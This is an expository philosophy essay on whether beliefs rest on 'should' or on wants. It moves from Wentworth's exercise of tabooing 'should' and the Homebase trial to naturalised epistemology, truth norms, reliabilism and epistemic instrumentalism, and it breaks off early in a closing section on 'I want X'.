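# Can one think without any "should"? What beliefs rest on when moral and motivational words are removed

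## The exercise of dropping "should", and the objection that it cannot be finished

Tabooing "should" is an exercise in which a person gives up the words "should", "good" and "bad", in thought as well as in speech, and states a fact, a consequence or a preference instead. John Wentworth posted instructions for it in January 2021 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning. He wanted to catch moral judgements that had slipped into his picture of the facts. One reader objected that the exercise cannot be finished, because anyone who keeps asking "why?" will find that every chain of reasons leads to another "should" or to an "I want". A person who removed those as well, the reader argued, would no longer be thinking. This raises the much older question of what beliefs rest on, and whether they all rest on something normative, that is, something about what people should do, believe or value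 rather than what is the case.

The word "taboo" comes from a party game in which a player has to get a partner to say "baseball" without using "bat", "hit" or a few other listed words. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, turned the game into a method in *Taboo Your Words*. Someone who gives up a word and its synonyms has to say what they meant by it. For example, two people argue over whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Without the word "sound", one says that the fall makes the air vibrate, the other says that nobody has the experience of hearing it, and they find that they agree. But if they disagree about whether Socrates will die after drinking hemlock, changing words won't settle it, because they expect different things to happen. Yudkowsky also rules out using a new word for the old idea, and allows only a description of what one would observe and of the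 mechanism behind it. Academic philosophers have a similar method, which LessWrong's *Rationalist Taboo* identifies as "unpacking", the expansion of a doubtful term into its component concepts.

### Vegetables and a homelessness trial

Under Wentworth's rule, a person who notices themselves thinking that they "should" do X, or that X is "good", stops and replaces the thought with "I like X", "X is useful for Y" or "X has consequence Z". The rule also bans words that carry a hidden value judgement, such as "healthy".

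Suppose someone eats vegetables because they are "good for me". With "good" forbidden, the question becomes what the vegetables do. The honest answer may be thin: a doctor said that people who eat plenty of them have fewer health problems. Wentworth counts even this as a gain, because the person now knows which part of the mechanism is missing, where before there was only a vague fact about goodness. He suspects that a good deal of popular belief about diet consists of such facts. People take home cooking to be less fattening than restaurant food, and fair-trade or local produce to be less fattening than the ordinary kind, and what the favoured foods share is virtue more than chemistry. (He offers no survey, and concedes that he may be picking his cases.)

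Another of Wentworth's examples comes from *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* (2015), an essay about the habit of blaming people who get involved with a problem but not those who ignore it. In 2010 New York City tested Homebase, a programme of case management, job help and emergency cash for households at risk of losing their homes. The city drew lots among eligible applicants and tracked the losers as a control group. Scott Stringer, the Manhattan borough president, said, "They should immediately stop this experiment." Wentworth rewrites this as a claim about consequences, "immediately stopping this experiment would ... for the homeless", and concludes that nothing fills the gap. The programme was already helping as many people as it could, so ending the trial would only have removed the label "control group" from people who were going without help anyway.

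The facts of the trial partly support him. The Real Deal's *City denies aid while testing housing program* (2010) reported that the programme reached close to 5,500 households a year and that 1,500 more went without because the money ran out. According to the ABA Journal, officials defended the trial on that ground. But The Tech's *‘Control group’ in NYC homeless study denied aid* (2010) reported that critics called on the city both to stop the study and to help every household it had refused, and the refusal was to last two years. Meeting the second demand would have made a difference, at least for the 200 or so households in the control group.

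*Evaluation of the Homebase Community Prevention Program* (Rolston, Geyer and colleagues, 2013) compared 150 families who had access to Homebase with 145 who did not. Over roughly 27 months, families with access spent an average of 9.6 nights in city shelters and the control families 32.2, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The estimate is imprecise (the 90% interval for the difference runs from about 3 nights to about 42), but the help was probably worth having. If the budget was fixed, helping those families would have meant refusing others, and Wentworth's "nothing" may still be right for homeless people as a whole. If there was extra money, it is wrong. Banning "should" therefore did not settle the dispute over the trial, but it turned a slogan into a question about budgets, which is roughly the purpose of the exercise.

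Part of Stringer's complaint is hard to restate even that way. He also said that the city should not make "guinea pigs" of vulnerable people, which is an objection to how the city treated them, whether or not anyone ended up worse off. Defenders of such trials need moral words too. J-PAL (2020), a research network that promotes randomised evaluations, holds that it would be unethical to withhold available help merely for a study, and that when places are short, a lottery may be the fairest way to allocate them. It is not obvious which consequence "fairest" stands for. One of Wentworth's readers, half joking, offered a preference instead, saying that stopping the trial would let that reader think less about the homeless.

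### Wentworth's claim, his caveats and the reply

From cases like these, Wentworth concludes that if the question "what is good?" comes up in the middle of a factual prediction, something has already gone wrong, because no physical law contains any morality at any level of description. He first says that epistemics, the business of finding out what is true, "should" contain no morality. He then points out his own slip and restates the claim without the word. If a model of the physical world relies on a moral statement, the model contains a factual error, even if its prediction happens to be right. A forecaster may still need to know that voters think a tax is unfair, but that is a fact about voters. The restatement is clearer than the original but weaker in one respect, because it describes where errors lie without instructing people how to think. Someone who did not mind errors would find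 no instruction in it.

He does not practise the exercise all the time, and he got most of the benefit in his first week. He warns that deleting the moral parts of a model will not by itself improve it, because those parts may serve a useful purpose that is hard to see, and one has to find out what it is before replacing them. He also advises people not to start unless they can give up moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, without also giving up morality.

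The reader who raised the objection had done the exercise and thought it worthwhile, but reported that it "pushed me out the other side". After enough tabooing, it seemed impossible to say anything without some kind of "should". In support, the reader cited a result from value learning, the attempt to infer what an agent wants from what it does. The reader added that people can examine their motivated reasons and greatly reduce them, but cannot get rid of them without giving up thinking. Wentworth replied that he generally lets things end in "I want X". He said one could go on to unpack the different kinds of wanting, but that this is not the purpose of the exercise.

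Wentworth and the reader disagree less than it first appears. Wentworth's list of permitted replacements included "I like X" from the start, so he never promised to remove wants, only to keep moral judgements out of factual models. The reader's claim is about thinking in general. But Yudkowsky's standard requires a replacement to describe observables or mechanisms, and "I want" could be just another label that describes neither. Another commenter proposed a harder version that also bans "truth", "real" and "fact", and replaces them with "accurate model" or "useful heuristic". The difficulty is that people use "accurate" and "useful" to express approval too.

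### "Should", wants and the gap between "is" and "ought"

The objection is easier to assess if we distinguish kinds of "should". "You should keep your promise" is moral. "You should have that tooth seen to" is prudential, because it concerns the person's own good. "You should believe her, she was there" is epistemic, because it applies a rule about how to form or revise beliefs, here something like "believe what the evidence supports". Philosophers call such a rule an epistemic norm. Many normative questions are therefore not moral ones. *Alienation and meta-ethics*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts whether to eat a cupcake or clip one's toenails as normative questions, though hardly anyone would call them moral. Wentworth aims his ban at moral and status judgements, but the objection relies mostly on the epistemic "should", as in the slip he caught in his own conclusion.

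Wants divide as well. A terminal want is for something for its own sake, an instrumental want for something as a means. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the example is a person whose sister has pneumonia. This person wants to give her penicillin and wants her to live, and English uses the same verb for both, but the first want would vanish at once if penicillin turned out to be poison. A small formula keeps the two apart. The expected utility of an action *a* is

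EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(*o*) is how much the agent wants that outcome. Give "sister lives" a utility of 1 and "sister dies" a utility of 0. If she has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, the two actions score 0.9 and 0.3, and the agent gives the drug. Beliefs are all in P and terminal wants are all in U. Change P, and the want for penicillin changes with it while the want for the sister's life stays put.

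The formula gives some support to each side. In the formula, wants cannot alter probabilities, as Wentworth would hope, but without U the agent has no basis for choosing, however good its probabilities. The formula also takes P as given, so it cannot show whether anyone could arrive at P without wanting something or following some norm.

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), observed that writers on morals move from sentences joined by "is" to sentences joined by "ought" without explaining the step. The usual reading is that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. The fact that penicillin cures pneumonia does not entail that one ought to give it to a sister who has pneumonia. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that one ought to save her. Wentworth's rule forbids the opposite step, from "ought" to "is". Under this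 rule, the claim that vegetables are good, in some unspecified sense, is no evidence about what they do to the body. Many people accept both rules. But if epistemic norms are real "oughts", then on the usual reading of Hume, a body of evidence does not by itself entail that one ought to believe something on the strength of it.

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard picture of how beliefs and wants differ in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man's list says "butter" and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by crossing out "butter". If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's list. Philosophers later called this difference "direction of fit", meaning that beliefs are to match the world, while the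 world is to match wants. The phrase "are to" itself sounds normative, and philosophers dispute whether it is more than a manner of speaking.

The grounding of a belief or a "should" is what it finally rests on when one keeps asking "why?". One eats vegetables to avoid illness, and avoids illness because it hurts and shortens life. Before long the only answer left is that one wants to live and not to hurt. One believes that vegetables prevent illness because the doctor said so, trusts the doctor because doctors rely on studies, and trusts the studies because studies of that kind have been right before. Philosophers call such a chain, in which each reason needs a further reason, the regress of justification. The objection needs the second chain to end in a want, as the first plainly does, but it is not clear that it does.

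### Four claims in one objection

The reader's comment starts with what one can say without "should" and ends with what happens to thinking once motives are removed. It contains several different claims, which a small example helps to separate. A hungry woman opens the fridge, sees three eggs and concludes that there are three eggs.

One claim is that "should" can't be translated into statements of fact, consequence or preference without losing some of its meaning. *Alienation and meta-ethics* describes a kind of realism on which what people should do might be wholly foreign to anything they care about. For example, it might be that they should maximise the amount of helium. If that is even coherent, "I should" and "I want" differ in meaning. But even if "should" can't be translated, it doesn't follow that the egg-counter ever needs it.

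A different claim is that belief is subject to norms. If the woman had seen three eggs and concluded that there were four, she would have made a mistake, and that seems to imply she broke a rule. On this view, the rule applies whether or not she is hungry, so it introduces a "should" that doesn't depend on what she wants.

Another claim is that wants drive belief. The woman looked because she was hungry, and without any wants she might never have looked at anything. This claim is about causes, and what causes someone to think need not be one of the reasons for what they believe. *What is/are the definition(s) of “Should”?* makes a related point with an imagined AI that stores propositions about a red apple. The AI also has code that turns propositions about what it should do into actions. That code cannot be another stored proposition, because without the code the AI would not function, whatever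 its memory contained.

The last claim is that wants justify belief, so that her hunger is part of what entitles her to think there are three eggs. This looks false, since hoping for four eggs would not have changed how many there were. In a subtler version, wants help set the standard by which a glance into the fridge counts as good enough. *The Purpose of Purpose* takes something like this position when it calls purpose "the ground of reasoning". To show that beliefs rest on wants, the objection has to establish that wants justify belief. The remark that thinking would stop without motives supports only the claim that wants drive belief.

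There are four main responses to these claims. The first is that finding out facts needs no "should", and that wants come in only when somebody has to decide what to look into or what to do. The second is that every belief rests on a want, because evidence alone never settles which standards of evidence to use. The third is that reasoning contains an "ought" that binds anyone who draws a conclusion, whatever that person wants. The fourth is that beliefs need no final ground, so people may believe things without a solution to the problem of the criterion (one needs a test to recognise truths, and some truths to trust the test).

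## The view that finding out facts needs no "should"

On this view, a belief about a matter of fact is an event with causes, and one can describe how people come to hold such beliefs without saying that anybody should do anything. Hunger may have sent the woman to the fridge, but what she believed after looking depended on the eggs and her eyesight. Most defenders of the view are naturalists, philosophers who expect the sciences to explain knowledge much as they explain digestion.

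### Reading a thermometer

A man wondering whether to wear a coat looks at the thermometer outside his kitchen window. Overnight the air has cooled the alcohol inside, which shrinks by about a thousandth of its volume with each degree, and the top of the column stands at the mark "4". Light from the glass reaches his eyes. He learned to read numerals as a child and has used thermometers for years, so seeing the column at that mark causes him to believe that it is 4 °C outside, and he takes the coat.

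The alcohol's movement involves no norm, but it is less clear that the later steps involve none. The mark means 4 °C only because people follow a convention for numbering temperatures. The man should read the column at eye level, because from below it seems to reach a higher mark and from above a lower one. If the thermometer is in the sun and reads 19 °C while frost covers the lawn, he should ignore the reading. And presumably he should believe that it is 4 °C only if it is.

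The convention is the easiest to deal with. David Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, distinguishes two senses of "norm". In the descriptive sense, a norm exists when the members of a society hold one another to some practice. In the prescriptive sense, to call a practice a norm is to say that it is worth keeping up. An anthropologist who reports that people use the Celsius scale need not recommend it, and the report is enough to explain the man's belief.

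The man's response to sunlight on the thermometer takes a little longer to explain, but it is also a sequence of causes. On earlier mornings he saw high readings, went out without a coat and froze. Because of those mornings, a high reading no longer makes him believe that it is warm when he sees sunlight on the thermometer. Philosophers who think that reasoning itself contains an "ought" will object that this explanation omits the fact that he takes the sunlight to be a reason for doubt. A defender of the view can answer that taking it as a reason just is responding to it in this way.

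### Advice as engineering

In 1969 W. V. Quine proposed that philosophers stop trying to justify science from outside and instead use science to study how the human body turns the stimulation of its senses into beliefs about the world. He called this naturalised epistemology. Critics including Jaegwon Kim and Hilary Putnam objected that it dropped the question of what people should believe.

In a reply quoted in *Epistemology as Engineering?* (Wrenn, 2006), Quine called normative epistemology "a branch of engineering". He described it as the technology of finding truth or, more cautiously, of prediction. It uses mathematics to expose the gambler's fallacy and psychology to expose optical illusions and wishful thinking. An engineer who says that a bridge should have thicker cables means that thinner ones will snap under the load. Once one states the purpose, which Quine called the "terminal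 parameter", only claims about cause and effect remain.

New York followed the advice "you should randomise" when it drew lots for its Homebase trial. Suppose that without help, half the applicants would spend 40 nights in shelters and the other half would spend 10, and that help saves every household 5 nights. If caseworkers give all the places to the high-risk half, the helped households average 35 nights and the rest average 10, so the programme seems to add 25 nights. If the city draws lots instead, each group will on average contain equal numbers of both kinds of household. The helped households then average 20 nights and the rest average 25, and the difference is the 5 nights that help saves. For someone who wants to know what the programme does, "you should randomise" sums up this arithmetic.

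The arithmetic holds whether or not anyone has that want. As Wrenn remarks, hammers make bad aerofoils even if nobody ever tries to fly with one. Quine also doesn't have to derive an "ought" from an "is". *Quine and the Naturalistic Fallacy* (Nuhlíček 2023) considers two readings of Quine, and on one of them Quine avoids that mistake because his norms come from a goal outside the science.

A difficulty remains, however, which Papineau noticed while working on his half of the symposium *Normativity and Judgement* (Papineau and Tanney 1999). He had assumed that "you ought to randomise" follows from "you want to know the effect" and "randomising is necessary for that". The philosopher John Broome persuaded him that it doesn't. The premises support only "you ought, if you want to know the effect, to randomise", and that "ought" still needs explaining. A follower of Quine can avoid the difficulty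 by keeping the arithmetic without the advice. Whether this loses some of the meaning of "should" is a question about translation, but the researcher still has everything needed to find out what the programme does.

### The rule "believe it only if it is true"

All such advice seems to rest on a rule, not itself advice, that one should believe something only if it is true. Many philosophers go further and hold that a state of mind is a belief only if this rule applies to it. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argued in *Against Content Normativity* (2009) that neither beliefs nor their contents are normative in this way, partly on the grounds that the rule cannot guide anyone.

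The man can follow an ordinary rule, such as "wear a coat when it is below 10 °C", by finding out the temperature, seeing that the rule applies and putting on his coat. The rule "believe that it is below 10 °C only if it is below 10 °C" cannot guide him in this way. To apply it, he has to find out whether it is below 10 °C, and by then he already has the belief on which he wanted guidance. The rule also doesn't correct his mistakes. If he misreads the thermometer and concludes that it is 14 °C, he will think the rule permits him to believe that. In a later restatement, which Steglich-Petersen quotes and criticises in *The No Guidance Argument*, they liken the rule to "an oracle that invariably tells you to figure out what to do yourself".

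Steglich-Petersen replies by imagining a woman who follows a different rule, to believe whatever is pleasant to believe. She consults her feelings about cold weather where the man consults the thermometer, and they may well end up with different beliefs. So the rule one accepts makes a difference. Glüer and Wikforss answer that this stretches "guidance" beyond its ordinary sense. Papineau defends the original rule in another way. Someone anxious to avoid error can adopt more specific rules, such as "believe it only if your informants are experts", and can check whether they are experts without having settled the matter itself.

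Both replies partly succeed, but they only defend a way of choosing between methods, and Quine's account also covers that choice. Looking at a thermometer tends to produce true beliefs about the temperature, and consulting one's feelings about it does not. The guidance argument therefore shows that the man does not use the bare rule in arriving at his belief, which is enough for the causal account of the thermometer, but it leaves open whether there is a truth norm.

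The rule might still be a standard for judging beliefs, even if nobody can use it to form them, but it is hard to word. "You ought to believe whatever is true" would oblige everyone to know everything, so some philosophers prefer a permission: one may believe something if and only if it is true. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The Transparent Failure of Norms to Keep Up Standards of Belief*, find this the most plausible version but too weak to explain what the norm was meant to explain. Opponents of truth norms suggest more simply that the word "correct" may only sort things into two kinds, here true and false beliefs, without implying anything about what anyone ought to do (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, 2009).

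### What truth is worth

Papineau thinks it depends on the case whether someone with a false belief has gone wrong in a way that matters. For him, truth is a descriptive property of beliefs, as speed is of cars. Someone who wants a fast car ought to tune the engine, and someone who needs true beliefs ought to use methods that produce them, but neither property implies an "ought" by itself. Doctors have a moral duty to find out how to cure diseases, but this requires no special norm of belief, just as the duty to drive carefully requires no special norm of motoring. Papineau follows Tottenham Hotspur, so he has a personal reason to get the fixture list right. Historians may value truth for its own sake, which he also counts as a personal value.

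Papineau tests this on cases where no ordinary value is at stake. John has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family. He feels well, believes he is healthy and does not take the test for it, which would make him miserable and help no one. Papineau holds that John has done nothing wrong. Anyone who believes in a separate norm of truth presumably has to say that John has some reason to take the test, and then say how much misery would outweigh that reason. Papineau can see no sensible way to weigh the two. Calling John's belief "unjustified" doesn't help, because such words presuppose that avoiding error is worthwhile. A chess player who does not care about winning, and whose opponent would be badly upset to lose, still has a "best" move, but it doesn't follow that she ought to play it.

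John's case is less decisive than it looks, because he only avoids evidence. It would be stranger if he had seen a test result showing that he was ill and still believed he was well. Papineau acknowledges that none of his examples is of that kind, and he grants for the sake of argument that people cannot help fitting their beliefs to the evidence they have. He explains this by the function of beliefs, which is to help people choose actions that will satisfy their desires, whatever those are. Beliefs could not do that if they followed people's wishes. Evolution therefore gave us the habit of responding to evidence, just as it made us blink when something flies at the eye. Someone who has bet a large sum on not blinking will blink anyway, though it is hardly true that they ought to.

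The comparison shows that a habit can be unavoidable without being a duty, but it does not show that this particular habit is not a duty. Papineau supports that further claim by appealing to economy, since another kind of "ought" is unnecessary if biology and ordinary values explain everything. Animals and infants give his view some additional support. They seem to have beliefs, as he pointed out in Papineau and Tanney, but they have no notion of a true belief and so can hardly be following a rule about having one.

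Papineau rejects any "should" that belongs to belief as such, but he keeps those that come from elsewhere. In 1999 he derived the "oughts" of belief either from morality or from a person's wanting the truth. By 2013 he held that they arise when an end is valuable, and that merely wanting it is not enough. A doctor ought to find out about cures even if she has no interest in them, and a list of her preferences would leave that out.

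### Good beliefs and reliable methods

The main objection to the causal account is that it explains how a belief arose but not whether the belief is any good. Glüer and Wikforss, in *Reasons for Belief and Normativity*, contrast someone who looks into the fridge and sees beer with someone who believes there is beer in it because of a knock on the head. The knock causes the belief but is in no sense a reason for it. Suppose a knock on the head had made the man believe that it was 4 °C. A physiologist could trace the causes of that belief in as much detail as those involved in his glance at the thermometer, but would find none of them marked "good" or "bad".

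Naturalists usually reply that "good" here means reliable, and that reliability is a matter of fact. In given conditions,

reliability of a method = true beliefs it produces ÷ all beliefs it produces.

Suppose the man notes his belief on a hundred mornings, and a nearby weather station shows he was within a degree on 96 of them, so his method scores 0.96. If a knock on the head made him believe "4 °C" every morning, even in a heatwave, he would be right only on the few mornings when it was about 4 °C. Unlike that belief, the reading varies with the weather. David Armstrong, as Wrenn describes his position, held that knowledge requires only a lawlike connection of this sort between a fact and a belief.

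Scientists establish such facts about their own methods. Neurons communicate by electrical signals, but functional MRI measures blood flow, which researchers use to infer where the brain is processing information. In an experiment that Wrenn recounts, Logothetis and colleagues (2001) measured blood flow and electrical signals at once. They found that blood flow tracked the signals coming into an area and the processing within it, but not the signals going out. Functional MRI is therefore good for locating input and poor for locating output, where "good" and "poor" describe how well blood flow correlates with each.

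The reply is vulnerable to what epistemologists call the generality problem. The man formed his belief by reading a thermometer, but also by reading an old thermometer, before breakfast, without his glasses. Each description picks out a different method with its own reliability score. The scores are all facts, but something has to determine which one matters for whether his belief is a good one. The natural answer is that it depends on what he wants to know, such as whether he can trust this thermometer on mornings like this one. That answer avoids norms but still relies on what he wants.

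### Why reliability?

Another open question is why reliability is the property to care about. A man who believed only that the temperature was between −50 and 60 °C would almost never be wrong, but he wouldn't know whether to take a coat. In Papineau and Tanney, Papineau says that people also want a method to deliver beliefs on matters of concern without taking too much time or effort. Someone who spends a month counting the blades of grass in his garden learns how many there are, but the answer isn't worth the time. Papineau sees no good reason to rank reliability above the other two aims.

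Quine had little to say to a person who did not care about prediction. He thought that successful prediction decides the game of science, as runs decide a game of baseball. This explains what science is but gives nobody a reason to take it up. Wrenn complains that Quine showed only that advice about means is possible and then assumed that epistemology needs nothing more. Such advice can be given equally well for bad ends. People may get more out of dinner if they eat with friends, and more out of heroin if they take it with friends, but these facts do not determine which is worth pursuing. Discussion continues in Gélineau's *The true, the good and the justified* (2025), which examines what part the value of truth plays in explaining epistemic norms.

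The most promising answer for a naturalist is that reliable beliefs are useful for almost any purpose. In the expected-utility formula, better probabilities help an agent whatever its utilities are. An accurate thermometer, for example, is as useful to a man who wants to get cold as to one who wants to stay warm. This answer does not extend to facts such as the names of Assyrian kings, at least for people who will never act on them. Where it does apply, the man's belief about the temperature still does not depend on what he wants, but the reliability of his method matters to him only because he wants things.

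## The view that every belief rests on a want

The naturalists hold that wants only give people a reason to care whether their beliefs are reliable, but other writers hold that the beliefs themselves rest partly on wants. They argue that evidence cannot settle which standards of evidence to use, so people must choose the standards that serve their ends. Gordon Seidoh Worley, who writes about knowledge on LessWrong, has defended a view of this kind. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), he concluded from the problem of the criterion that people have to choose their basic assumptions by something other than how likely they are to be true. His book *Fundamental Uncertainty* (2026) bases that choice on what people care about.

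### From a kettle to a theory of knowledge

Worley's argument starts with machines that regulate themselves. His example in *Fundamental Uncertainty Chapter 7*, an early draft of part of the book, is an electric kettle. A thermometer turns the water's temperature into a voltage, and a switch cuts the power to the heating element when the voltage reaches the level for boiling. The parts form a loop because the element heats the water, which changes the reading that controls the element. Worley calls the state the loop works towards, here a reading of 100 °C, its telos, from the Greek for "end". A toaster has a purpose given by its designers, but it has no telos because nothing in it measures how toasted the bread is.

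No sensor can pass on everything about what it measures. The kettle's thermometer registers nothing about the water's colour or minerals. Its signal is a drastic compression, and what it keeps depends on what the kettle is for. Worley adds that the thermometer merely changes the voltage on a wire unless it is part of the loop, where the voltage represents whether the water is boiling. He thinks people consist of many such loops, in which the senses send signals to the brain and the brain moves the muscles, which changes what the senses pick up next. Everything people know has therefore passed through signals that kept what served some purpose and lost the rest. In a comment under his essay *The Problem of the Criterion* (2021), Worley concludes that all knowledge is uncertain, because of the compression, and teleological, meaning that it depends on a purpose.

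*The Origin of Uncertainty*, a short statement of the book's thesis, applies this to priors, the probabilities a person starts with before seeing the evidence. Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising probabilities, but it doesn't determine where to start. Worley rejects the common conclusion that the starting point is therefore arbitrary, arguing that people choose priors that are useful to them. What is useful depends on what they care about, and evolution made them care about survival and reproduction.

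Much of this is plausible, but the kettle example also shows the argument's limits. The kettle's job explains why it contains a thermometer and not a camera, but the thermometer reads 63 °C at a particular moment because of the water. A kettle for green tea might switch off at 80 °C, but it would give the same reading as Worley's when the water is at 63 °C. Worley relies on this himself when he explains that people with different goals agree about so much because they all pursue those goals in the same physical world, and an accurate picture of it helps nearly all of them.

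Two reviewers of the book dispute this. Stanislav Krym, in *Fundamental Uncertainty: Alternate Framework and Pointwise Reduction*, agrees that what people know depends on where they directed their efforts, but denies that the truth they find there depends on what they care about. The other, who posts as TAG, argues in *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty* that this dependence is hard to establish if one distinguishes truth from usefulness and defines truth as correspondence with reality. Worley welcomed Krym's criticism, but wrote in *Winners of the Fundamental Uncertainty Essay Contest* that it had not changed his mind.

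A purpose also differs from a want, as Worley explains in *The Purpose of Purpose*. He may desire cake, while the purpose behind the desire is to stay alive. He identifies purpose with feedback that works towards a target, which a kettle has without wanting anything. But if this is all a purpose is, one can describe it completely without a "should", and Wentworth could accept every step of the argument.

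Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, complained in a comment on Worley's 2021 essay that it mixes several questions, including how people and animals come to know things and what people should consider themselves to know. Worley answered that the first question interested him most, and that he had little to add on the second except that people should be fundamentally uncertain. The kettle example helps explain where knowledge comes from, but it is much less help in judging whether a particular belief is justified.

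### "Should" as a fact about a person

Nate Soares gives a similar account of action in a series of essays about living without guilt. When a friend could not make herself clean her room, he suggested that she stop forcing herself. She might find that she didn't mind the mess, and then she could leave it. Otherwise some part of her would begin to worry about it, and she could clean the room because she wanted it clean.

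Soares holds that nothing outside people lays down what they should do. What someone should do is a fact about that person's brain and situation, including what they know and how much time they have. With enough computing power and detailed knowledge of that brain, one could work out the answers and print them as a list. He suspects most people would expect chores and neglected duties, but he thinks the list would read more like a plan for making the world as good as that person could make it.

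On Soares's account, every "should" about action rests on wants, but beliefs about what one should do do not rest on wants. If the list is a fact about the friend's brain, she can be wrong about what is on it and has to find out, as with any other fact. Hoping to find "leave the room as it is" on the list will not put it there. His account therefore fits the naturalists' view of belief.

### Evidence as a means to an end

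Philosophers have developed a more exact theory, epistemic instrumentalism, on which a person has a reason to believe something because the belief would serve their ends. Rain gives someone a reason to carry an umbrella if they want to stay dry. In the same way, a thermometer reading gives someone a reason to believe that it is cold if that belief would serve their ends.

The theory has to specify which ends count. Suppose a rich eccentric offers a scientist a laboratory on condition that she believes the Earth is flat. The belief would serve her ends and might lead her to many truths later, but the offer is no evidence about the Earth's shape. Richard Foley dealt with such cases in *The Theory of Epistemic Rationality* (1987) by defining the relevant goal as *now* having true beliefs and *now* not having false ones. Roughly, a belief is rational for someone if they would think, on careful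 reflection, that holding it is an effective means to that goal. The offer does not make the scientist's belief rational, because she would be wrong about the Earth at the moment she accepted it.

Hilary Kornblith argued, without relying on a special desire for truth, that true beliefs are useful for almost any purpose, so anyone who wants anything at all has a reason to want a mind that produces them. His example, in a 1993 paper that Müller and Díaz (2025) discuss in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, is a buyer who needs true beliefs to work out which of two toasters is the better purchase. *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* gives this approach some support. A moral reason to be moral makes sense, but it is far from clear what a purely epistemic reason to want true beliefs would be.

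In *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Côté-Bouchard separates instrumentalism about the norms themselves from instrumentalism about what gives them their force. Someone could hold that epistemic norms are advice about how to reach the truth, as Quine did when he compared them to engineering, and still think that people are bound to seek the truth whether they want it or not. To show that beliefs rest on wants, the instrumentalist must also show that the norms get their force from wants.

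### Being told how a film ends

Thomas Kelly argued against that claim in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003). He does not care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and being right about it would serve none of his aims. Yet if he stumbles on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he has a strong reason to believe it, the same reason he would have if he had looked for the evidence. Kelly would also rather not know how a film ends before he sees it. If somebody tells him anyway, he gains a reason to believe that it ends that way, even though the belief serves none of his aims and frustrates one.

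Instrumentalists have mostly answered that Kelly has overlooked a relevant aim. Kornblith's argument suggests that a belief might matter to some later decision. Mark Schroeder (2007) extends this idea with the example of Mary, who wants new shoes. A mistake about how many moons Jupiter has could lead her into a chain of other mistakes, one of which could get in the way of buying shoes. Her desire for shoes would then give her a reason to believe that Jupiter has a certain number of moons only if it has that many.

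But such a reason would be extremely weak. An astronomer's photographs are strong evidence about Jupiter, while the chance that an error about its moons will keep Mary from having her shoes is close to nil. If her reason to believe came from her desire, its strength should vary with that chance, but it appears to depend on the photographs instead. Schroeder can deny that the strength of a reason depends on how much it promotes a desire, but then the strength of Mary's reason comes mostly from the evidence.

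Michelle Dyke (2020) locates the aim in a person's community. On her view, communities want their members to have true beliefs and set standards to promote them, which give members reasons to comply whatever their private aims are. This explains why Kelly's lack of interest in Russell makes no difference to his reasons for belief. But it makes those reasons depend on what his community happens to want. If everyone in his community came to dislike hearing how films end, a friend who told him the ending of one would still give him a reason to believe it.

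Steglich-Petersen, who defended the truth rule against the charge that it guides nobody, accepts only part of Kelly's verdict. In a 2018 paper, he argues that evidence only makes a belief permissible. People ought to form the belief if they also have a practical reason to find out the truth, as the owner of a chemical lawn repair kit has reason to find out whether it harms the environment. Kelly would then be free to have no opinion about Russell's hands, which seems reasonable, since nobody can attend to everything. But he is surely not free to look at the evidence and conclude that Russell was right-handed. An instrumentalist might say that anyone who forms a belief thereby takes on the aim of getting it right, but then the person need not have wanted this beforehand.

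Müller and Díaz asked members of the American public about such cases in two surveys, with 189 and 301 respondents. In one story, Nancy has no desire to know the official beverage of Delaware, but her reliable friend Brett tells her that it is milk. Many respondents did not accept that the character in their story was indifferent. In the first survey 69 people, and in the second 106, judged that the character preferred true beliefs on the matter to false ones. Respondents who accepted that the character had reliable information and no interest or preference still tended to agree that the character ought to believe the information. Their average agreement was about 5.5 on a seven-point scale in the first survey and 5.6 in the second.

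The surveys also included statements meant to capture the instrumentalists' replies. In the first, agreement that the character ought to believe did not correlate significantly with the statements based on Kornblith and Schroeder. When Müller and Díaz considered all the statements together, only the statement that the character should prefer to believe in line with the available information reliably predicted that agreement in both surveys. They take this to favour versions of instrumentalism that appeal to the aims people should have. The support is modest, since in the second survey the three statements tested accounted for only 16% of the variation in people's answers. And a person who *should* have a certain aim may not have it. If that "should" gives Nancy a reason to believe Brett, the reason does not rest on anything she wants.

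### Three meanings of "rests on"

The claim that a belief rests on a want can mean that the want caused the belief, that it led the person to ask the question the belief answers, or that it justifies the belief. The beliefs about the film's ending and Delaware's milk are useful tests because the first is unwelcome and the second is trivial.

Wants cause some beliefs. Parents who long for their child to be gifted may come to believe it on thin evidence. But Kelly's wants did not cause his belief about the film, which he acquired in spite of them, and the want that led to Nancy's belief was Brett's. Kelly and Nancy might never have learned to understand speech if they had wanted nothing as children, but those wants would equally underlie their understanding of everything they have been told, including things they rightly rejected, so they can't help to tell a good belief from a bad one.

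Worley's argument comes closer to supporting the claim that wants select which questions people ask. People know more about their own street than about a street in Bakersfield because they have had to find their way home. But the claim does not hold for every belief, since Kelly did not ask about the ending and Nancy did not ask about milk. Worley could answer that the selection happened much earlier, when evolution gave people ears that respond to voices and brains that remember what friends say. This is a fair point about human beings, but evolution has no wants, and no want of Nancy's led her to Delaware.

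Wants don't justify the answer here, just as they didn't in the example of the eggs in the fridge. Brett would be just as reliable if Nancy had been hoping for orange juice, and Kelly's wish not to know the ending doesn't weaken the testimony of someone who has seen the film. What they want could affect how much checking is sensible. If Nancy were about to bet her house on the answer, she might look it up before relying on Brett's word. She would be checking to get better evidence, but the bet itself wouldn't be evidence for or against the answer.

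### What "I want X" can support

Wentworth accepted that a chain of reasons can end in "I want X". That sentence can report a fact about the speaker, or it can express the want itself.

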